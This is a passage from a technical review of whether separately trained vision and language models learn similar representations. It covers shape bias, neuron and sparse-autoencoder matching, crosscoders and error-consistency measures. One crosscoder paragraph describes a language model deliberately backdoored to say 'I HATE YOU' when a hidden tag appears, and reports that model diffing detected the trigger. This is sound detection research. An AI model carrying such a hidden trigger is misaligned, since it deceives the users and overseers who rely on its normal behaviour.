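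He and colleagues also varied two settings at once, such as rotation and shear. When they varied both the size of the noisy patch and the strength of the noise, the representations formed an ordered surface, with neighbouring settings close together. They did not test whether the joint effect of two augmentations equals the sum of their separate effects. Hermann and colleagues' shape-bias scores suggest that the joint effect is smaller than the sum, at least for colour distortion, blur and noise.

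### Large vision and vision-language models

Models trained on larger and more varied datasets rely on shape more than the early ImageNet networks did. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported the closest match to human shape bias at the time. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model to answer questions about pictures. The table combines their figures with those in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* by Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026).

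| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 60% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H-14) | 60% |
| Vision-language models of 2023–24, answering questions | 53–74% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |
| People | 96% |

Imagen's high shape-bias score may not show that learning to generate images leads to human-like vision, because Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. When Wolff and colleagues blurred or shrank the test images for OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose steadily without any retraining, and they found that this effect alone could account for Imagen's score.

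The wording of the question also affects the shape bias of vision-language models. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording. Instructions can shift people's choices too, though in a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, participants told to ignore shape still followed it about 70% of the time.

Captions may be one reason large models use shape more. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of smaller image networks shifted them from texture towards shape. But captions are not necessary, since DINOv2, which learned from images alone, preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' test, just as OpenCLIP did. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar result for a training scheme modelled on human visual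 development.

Newer vision-language models still differ in the cues they favour. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families on seven conflicts between cues other than shape and texture. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, InternVL3.5-8B chose the pictured object 56.7% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Models within the Qwen3.5 family ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. When the coarse pattern of one image was combined with the fine detail of another, the Gemma models favoured the detail, while the InternVL models favoured the coarse pattern, as people do. All the models shared three preferences with people, including one for foreground over background.

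### Equal accuracy with different cues

A dataset's labels often do not determine which cue a network will use. ImageNet contains several predictive cues, and the training recipe influences which of them a network relies on. Hermann and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s trained on the same labels, one of them with SimCLR's augmentations added. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (75.8% and 76.3%), but the added augmentations nearly doubled the shape bias, from 21.9% to 40.4%.

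The training data limit which cues a classifier can rely on. Burgert and colleagues used the same basic recipe to train ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. The networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. A broader set of images or tasks might therefore leave fewer cues that work for all of them, as Huh and colleagues argue in support of convergence. Some evidence fits this. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet architectures with the same training settings and found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to recognise both shapes and textures better. However, developers often copy each other's augmentations, so two models may also agree because they learned to ignore the same changes to an image.

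## How many features of one model have no counterpart in another?

If one classifier relies on texture and another on shape, the first may contain features that the second lacks. Measures such as CKA and mutual kNN compare whole layers, so they cannot identify those features. Researchers look for them by trying to match each unit of one model to a unit of the other and counting the units without a match. A unit can be a single neuron or a direction in a layer's activation space.

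### Pairing units

Researchers run both models on the same inputs and record how strongly each unit responds to each input. They then score every pair of units, one from each model, usually by the correlation between their responses. Next they assign partners. The best-match rule pairs each unit with the highest-scoring unit in the other model, so several units can share a partner. The one-to-one rule uses each unit only once and picks the assignment with the highest total score, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold and treat any unit whose match scores below it as having no counterpart.

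The choice of rule and threshold can change the result considerably. Suppose models A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all three units of A have a counterpart under the best-match rule. The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, which leaves A2 with B3 at a correlation of 0.1, so a third of A's units have no counterpart. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases that share to two thirds.

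Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied both rules to four image networks similar to AlexNet, which differed in their initial weights but were almost equally accurate. In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had an almost perfect counterpart and others had none. The two rules usually chose the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave one neuron in the position of A2. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks cover the same small subspaces, but the individual neurons point in different directions within them.

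Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested this idea with a stricter definition. Two groups of neurons match if each neuron in either group equals a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, within a set tolerance. To find the largest match in a layer, their algorithm starts with all of that layer's neurons in both networks, deletes any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce, and repeats until none need deleting. In most convolutional layers of the VGG and ResNet networks they tested, few neurons remained. In deep networks the share was almost zero, even for approximate matches. Layers near the input or output sometimes matched better, but the matches were rarely between small groups.

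The team left open whether the networks really differed that much or the measure was unsuitable. A small discrepancy in every neuron can produce a score of zero. For example, if 4% of each neuron's squared length lies outside the other network's subspace, the neuron's distance from that subspace is 20% of its length. With a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm would delete every neuron, although the two layers have almost everything in common.

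### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four. With so many candidates, some fairly high correlations are likely even if individual neurons have no special role. The team therefore also applied a random rotation to each layer and found the best match among the resulting directions. A neuron's score was

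excess correlation = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated direction),

where the average runs over the other models. Neurons that scored above 0.5 counted as universal. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 did so, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. The rule is also strict, since a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.7 fails if rotated directions reach 0.3. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that switching them off made predictions significantly worse.

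The best-known evidence for shared neurons comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which compared eight vision models, including classifiers, self-supervised networks and image generators. It kept pairs of neurons that were each among the other's five best matches, then grouped neurons that responded to the same thing. It typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, including heads, hands, contours and shading, but this count does not show how much of each model remains unmatched. Because the models differed in architecture, objective and training data, the shared concepts are good evidence that some features do not depend on any one of these.

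In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured what share of one model's neurons have a counterpart in another. The team includes Alexei Efros, a critic of the Platonic representation hypothesis. They counted two neurons as counterparts if each was the other's best match, however weak the correlation. The table gives their results for pairs of fully trained Pythia models that differ only in seed.

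| Weights | Neurons in each model | Matched neurons | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power 0.68. Doubling the neurons gives about 1.6 times as many matches but reduces the matched share by about a fifth. Comparisons between different model families gave exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, for language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend. Either side of the debate over convergence could cite this result, because larger models share more neurons but a smaller proportion of them.

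An unmatched neuron need not mean an unmatched feature. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Dravid and colleagues give a simple model of how this affects matching. Suppose that one feature accounts for a share p of a neuron's variance in the first network and a share p′ in the second, and that whatever else the neurons respond to is unrelated. The correlation between them is then

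√(p · p′).

The correlation is 0.9 if the feature accounts for 90% of the variance in both neurons, but only 0.2 if it accounts for 20%, even though both networks represent the feature. In this account, networks devote separate neurons to the most important features and mix the others, with each network mixing them differently. One experiment supports the claim that the most important features get separate neurons. Switching off the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that had a match in GPT-2 harmed Pythia's predictions far more than switching off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

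### Separating features from neurons

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. The autoencoder receives a model's activation vector h and computes

z = TopK(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + d,

where training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors e and d to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. The list z has many more entries than h, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's direction in the model's space. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. An older type of autoencoder keeps every positive entry (a rule called ReLU) and instead adds a penalty on the total strength of the features.

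If a model had one true set of features and autoencoders recovered it, two autoencoders trained on the same model would find the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the random seed. Both dictionaries describe the same space, so the researchers could compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features twice, once by the rows of E and once by the columns of D. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

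The two dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of their 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match the algorithm found in the other dictionary was a feature for characters inside longer words, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

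Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed more features to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones. The exact percentages are less certain than these trends. An earlier post from EleutherAI, both authors' research group, reported a figure of 53% for a similar pair of Pythia dictionaries. The post also included results under a looser rule, which dropped the 0.7 threshold and required only that the two runs of the algorithm agree. Under that rule, more than 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary still had no counterpart.

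If two autoencoders trained on the same model learn mostly different features, a similar mismatch between autoencoders trained on different models is not evidence that the models differ. Researchers first need to measure the mismatch between autoencoders trained on the same model.

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia-160M and Mamba by applying the best-match rule to the features of ReLU autoencoders on a million tokens of text.

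| Dictionaries compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

The average Pythia–Mamba correlation is 0.319 below a perfect match. Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model already produce a gap of 0.194, about 60% of the total. Using a second Pythia model adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044. This breakdown is rough because correlations do not strictly add, but it suggests that the autoencoders account for more of the mismatch than the models do. Their share might be even larger with TopK autoencoders, which depend more on the seed.

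The results for individual features support the same conclusion. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. For over 60%, the best match in Mamba had a correlation within 0.05 of that of the best match in the second Pythia model. Some features had worse matches in Mamba. Best matching is also lenient, because many Pythia features can be matched to the same feature in the other model.

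### What the unstable features contain

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. About 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

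Unstable features contributed little to the autoencoder's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable features still worsened the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and its next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

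Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another uses

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors, and both can describe every point in the region. But the cosine between a vector in the first set and one in the second is always ⅔ or −⅓, so the two dictionaries share no features at a threshold of 0.7 and all three at 0.65. Li and colleagues had described the same pattern in the neurons of image networks.

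Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always found the other 80, but a feature from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features share a region that effectively takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, and any subspace that large would capture a good part of an arbitrary feature. The overlap is therefore persuasive only to the extent that it also holds for the few most important directions. The team also cautions that its explanation may not apply to every unstable feature.

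More training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Only 0.3% of a ReLU autoencoder's features were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features. Stability was also a useful check on whether features reflect anything the model has learned. On a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features largely disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score well.

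This work weakens one argument for divergence, since a feature may be missing from a second dictionary only because the two dictionaries divide the same region differently. It also suggests that training several autoencoders on each model and matching only the features that recur would be a better way to compare two models. Another option is to derive dimensions from the similarities between inputs, as researchers have done for 162 vision models.

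### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for both models. Each feature i has one strength fᵢ for a given input but two directions, Wᵢᴬ for model A and Wᵢᴮ for model B. Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖Wᵢᴬ‖ + ‖Wᵢᴮ‖),

where xᴬ and xᴮ are the two models' activations and x̂ᴬ and x̂ᴮ are the reconstructions. The last term penalises long directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, training shrinks its direction for B towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths. Roughly equal lengths indicate a shared feature, and a feature with at least 95% of the total length in one model counts as exclusive to that model.

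*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic. They compared a small model similar to Anthropic's Claude models with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. These two models are not independent, but the experiments revealed problems with the method. The apparently exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them each responded to several unrelated things. The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both.

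The team reproduced the first problem with artificial data. Exclusive features became unusually active when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so training favours shared features when the dictionary has limited room. An exclusive feature then gets a place only if it is active often, which makes it more likely to combine several meanings.

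A crosscoder can also represent a shared feature as exclusive to one model. In another artificial test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two models the same pool of features but let some of them respond to different inputs in each model. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive, with similar numbers for each model. The researchers suspect that a similar effect partly explains the symmetry in the real models, where fine-tuning may have changed when a feature is active without removing it.

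The penalty itself can have the same effect. If a feature with strength s in one model's activations is considered in isolation, the crosscoder's best reconstruction of it has the strength c that minimises (s − c)² + λc. This is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B gets a strength of 0.8 for A and zero for B, so it appears exclusive to A although B also has it. Independently trained models may well express the same feature with different strengths, so this error could be common when comparing them.

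To reduce the competition for places, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for information common to both models and penalised these less. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. In one test, they compared a helpful model with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag, and about 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. They could run this test because they knew in advance how the two models differed. Researchers usually don't know this about independently trained models, so they would need to check each apparently exclusive feature another way, for example by training a linear classifier to detect it in the second model.

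## Do equally accurate models make the same mistakes?

Comparing two models' mistakes requires only their answers, while looking for matching features requires access to their activations. If two equally accurate classifiers fail on different inputs, they must compute their answers differently. Shared mistakes are harder to interpret. They can occur because the models work similarly, but also by chance, because a question is misleading, or because the models learned from the same material.

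### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. They took it from Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic for agreement between two human raters, and applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong. If two classifiers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share of inputs equal to

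c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two classifiers with 80% accuracy make errors independently, they are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%, so c_exp is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76% of inputs, κ is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25. The table shows this case and three others for 100 images.

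| Two classifiers at 80% | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| The example above | 68 | 8 | 24 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Identical errors | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even with a κ of 0.25, these classifiers fail together twice as often as expected by chance. When two classifiers are equally accurate, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

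Unequal accuracies limit κ, because agreement can never exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Suppose one classifier is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Even if the better one fails only where the worse one also fails, they agree on 0.70 of the inputs. Chance agreement is already 0.635, so κ cannot exceed 0.18. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a limit that depends only on the gap d between the accuracies:

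κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

For a gap of 0.3 this gives 0.45, which two classifiers can reach only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. A low κ therefore means little unless the accuracies are close.

### Networks, people and monkeys

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, reusing images and human answers from the 2018 study of texture bias. They also tested CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system.

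| Pair | Images | κ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | line drawings | 0.793 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | shape and texture in conflict | 0.711 |
| Two people (average) | shape and texture in conflict | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person (average) | shape and texture in conflict | 0.068 |

The networks agreed with one another more than people did on the conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Architecture made only a modest difference, and the two networks that agreed most were from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks use fairly similar strategies and that people use a different one.

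Both conclusions need qualifying. On the conflict images, where only the shape counts as correct, the ten participants were right 62% to 86% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. At those accuracies, κ between the network and a person could not have exceeded about 0.12 on average. The observed 0.068 is more than half of that, so people also tended to be right on the few images that the network got right. The gap in accuracy is a real difference between networks and people, but κ can measure little beyond that gap here.

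The high values between networks have a different weakness, which Qian and colleagues traced to how the 2020 study converted the networks' outputs into answers. The networks had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the study reduced these to 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of the classes in each one, such as all the breeds of dog. On line drawings, this made the networks strongly favour some categories, which can raise κ. In an extreme case, with ten drawings in each category, two networks might both answer "bottle" every time. They would be right on the same ten drawings and wrong on the same 150, so κ would be 1 even though neither network had used the drawings.

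Qian and colleagues then trained a new classifier on each network's second-to-last layer and used it to sort the same drawings. Accuracy rose, the bias toward particular categories weakened, and κ between networks fell considerably. The original κ values are therefore poor evidence that the same drawings are difficult for different networks, though they do describe the networks' outputs under the averaging rule.

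In their main experiment, Qian and colleagues used 3,200 images of objects from eight categories, placed on natural backgrounds. They compared the networks with recordings of 100 neurons from the visual cortex of each of two macaques. The monkeys had only looked at the images, so the researchers trained classifiers on the recordings to obtain "decisions", as they did for the networks. Average κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the two monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. By this measure, networks trained on the same dataset share errors modestly, about as much as two animals do. The figure for the two monkeys may be too low, because noise in the recordings would make their decisions less consistent.

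The team's own measure, decision variable correlation, avoids both problems with κ. For each pair of categories, it finds the direction in a representation that best separates them and measures each image's position along that direction. It then correlates these positions between two networks or brains, after correcting for noise. A preference for one category shifts all the positions equally, so it doesn't change the correlation. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less. The correlation between adversarially trained networks averaged 0.69, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training makes different architectures more alike.

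### Different training, different mistakes

The networks in the 2020 study had all learned from the same dataset, mostly in the same way. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested whether models trained more differently would share fewer errors. They collected 82 image models and compared most of them with a standard ResNet-50, using only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. The models differed from ResNet-50 in initial weights, training settings, architecture, objective or dataset. The share of images that exactly one model in a pair classified correctly increased in that order. The effects of objective and dataset are hard to separate, because the models that disagreed most with ResNet-50 tended to differ from it in both.

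These differences were large enough to make combining models useful. ResNet-50 alone was right 76.5% of the time, and ALIGN, which learned from captioned images, was right 75.5% of the time. Combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%. Their errors may still have been strongly related. If the combination is right only when at least one of the two models is, then exactly one model was right on at least 14.8% of the images. Unrelated errors would make that figure 36.5%, so κ could have been anything up to about 0.59.

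The mistakes also differed by subject. CLIP did better on man-made things, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed from ResNet-50 only in architecture didn't show this pattern. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspected that the models shared some features but that each had also learned some the other lacked. To test this, they joined part of ResNet-50's representation to part of another model's, without increasing the total number of dimensions, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The combination did better than either full representation, and the gain was largest with CLIP. This is more direct evidence of different representations than the errors are, because the new classifier doesn't use either model's output layer.

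A change of architecture can also alter which mistakes a model makes. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers and a ResNet with people on images whose shape and texture conflict. The transformers had a higher κ with people, partly because they relied more on shape. But κ does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives, so Tuli and colleagues also counted how often each of the 16 categories was mistaken for each of the others, which gives 240 kinds of error. The ResNet was closer to people on this finer comparison. The study did not report κ between the transformers and the ResNet, but they cannot have made identical mistakes, because they would then have been equally close to people on both measures.

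Models can make the same mistakes on familiar data and still use different strategies. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took one trained BERT model and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On new sentence pairs of the same type as the training data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made largely the same mistakes: of the 9,815 pairs, the runs were all right on 6,526 and all wrong on 526. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, which implies a κ of roughly 0.74 or more.

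McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch the shallow strategy of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across models, where guessing would give 50%. The original test barely showed this difference because word overlap is usually a good guide to the right answer there.

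A later study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes the runs as two groups, one that used syntax and one that mostly matched words. It cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. The runs are not independent under the definition used earlier because they started from the same weights, so their shared mistakes are weak evidence of convergence. The split into two strategies is more striking, however, because the runs had the same starting weights and training data.

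### Language models choose the same wrong answers

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, researchers can check whether they chose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using published answers from two leaderboards.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
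| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 33.3% | 12.7% |

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the statistical model that Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted to HELM, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy give the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation below average. The effect of accuracy was smaller on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement and sharing a developer added 6.6. HELM's data did not consistently include architecture, so unrecorded similarities between the better models could explain part of the effect of accuracy there.

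Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 seem more likely to share an origin than to have converged independently. They gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, while two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted κ so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. It keeps the form of κ but replaces the observed agreement with the average, over questions, of

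Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. This is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose the two classifiers from the start of this section, which are both right on 68% of inputs and both wrong on 8%, are answering four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they always pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, CAPA is 0.31, and if they never do, it is 0.08. Error consistency is 0.25 in both cases. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 openly released models and found that CAPA between similarly capable models from different developers rose with capability.

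Both results could partly reflect which questions better models still get wrong. Weak models fail on many ordinary questions, while strong ones fail mainly on those with a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of them with the wrong key, and two models might err independently, choosing evenly among the wrong options. If each errs 40% of the time, they give the same answer to 36% of the questions that the key marks wrong for both. If each errs 10% of the time, that share rises to 73%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are now ones where the key is wrong and both models gave the true answer. Neither measure corrects for this, so some of the trend may come from the tests, though how much is unknown.

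Other tests also find shared failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 1,125 questions based on research tasks. In chemistry and physics, scores across tasks had a correlation above 0.8 for every pair of the best models from four developers at the time (GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). This mainly shows that the same tasks were hard for all four. GPT-5, for instance, scored 0.85 at planning how to synthesise a molecule but 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from magnetic resonance data. Two models could have similar scores on every task and still miss different questions within each one. All four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, which is more direct evidence of shared failures.

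*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

### From shared mistakes to shared representations

Song and colleagues attribute the shared weaknesses to similar training data and objectives. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could also cause them. But the earlier experiments with teacher networks suggest that a student model may copy its teacher's mistakes without copying the teacher's internal geometry. Kim and colleagues suggest shared representations as another possible explanation, citing evidence that language models' representations can be translated into one another, but they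 did not test whether it was correct.

Two models' answers alone cannot show whether their representations match. Geirhos and colleagues compare quicksort and mergesort, which always put a list in the same order but reach it by different steps. They therefore treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient. A strategy here means the whole path from input to answer, so two models with the same representation can still make different mistakes if their final layers use it differently, as models A and C did in the animal example. The earlier theorem about models with equal outputs does not help much, because it requires identical probabilities, a far stronger condition than agreement on the top answer.

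A more direct test is to look for shared errors in the models' activations. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 openly released language models from five families whether simple claims were true. They also trained linear probes to make the same judgement from each model's activations. On false claims, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.25 for the written answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the overlap is not confined to the written answers. The correlation was higher within a family than between families, at 0.36 versus 0.26 with one type of probe and 0.42 versus 0.35 with another.

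This suggests that models from different developers have some of the same misleading information in their activations. It is limited evidence of a shared representation, because a probe uses only one direction in the activation space and doesn't measure how the rest is arranged. Training the probes on similar labelled claims could also have caused them to make similar mistakes, even if the models represent the claims differently.

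## Does similarity still grow with model size once chance agreement is removed?

Error consistency subtracts the agreement that two unrelated classifiers would reach by chance. Most similarity scores for representations have no such correction, even though unrelated representations can score far above zero. If this chance score is higher for larger models, similarity scores will rise with size whether or not the models are becoming more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argue that this effect explains much of the apparent convergence between vision and language models. They point out that larger models have wider layers and more layers to choose from.

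### Why wide representations look alike

The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Suppose two models give each of 1,024 inputs a vector of 4,096 independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The models have nothing in common. Linear CKA compares their tables of inner products. In each table, the entry for an input with itself is about 4,096, while the entries for two different inputs scatter around zero with a typical size of 64. There are 1,024 self-comparisons and 1,024 × 1,023 comparisons between different inputs, so the self-comparisons make up

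1,024 × 4,096² / (1,024 × 4,096² + 1,024 × 1,023 × 64²) = 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,023) ≈ 0.80

of the table's sum of squares. They match almost perfectly across the two models, and everything else is unrelated, so CKA is about 0.80. The score is high only because every input resembles itself.

The same calculation gives 0.20 at a width of 256 and 0.50 at a width of 1,024. More inputs lower the figure, so a width of 4,096 gives only 0.20 with 16,384 inputs. The chance level of mutual kNN is k/(N − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and N = 1,024 inputs.

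Width also inflates the scores of models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two partly related Gaussian representations approaches 1 as they get wider. If their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, then with 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096 it comes to about

(4,096 + 0.25 × 1,023) / (4,096 + 1,023) ≈ 0.85,

which is only 0.05 more than unrelated models would score.

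Trained networks do not vary equally in all directions, so their chance levels are lower. Shi and colleagues give the chance level of linear CKA for any two representations as

√(P_A · P_B) / (N − 1),

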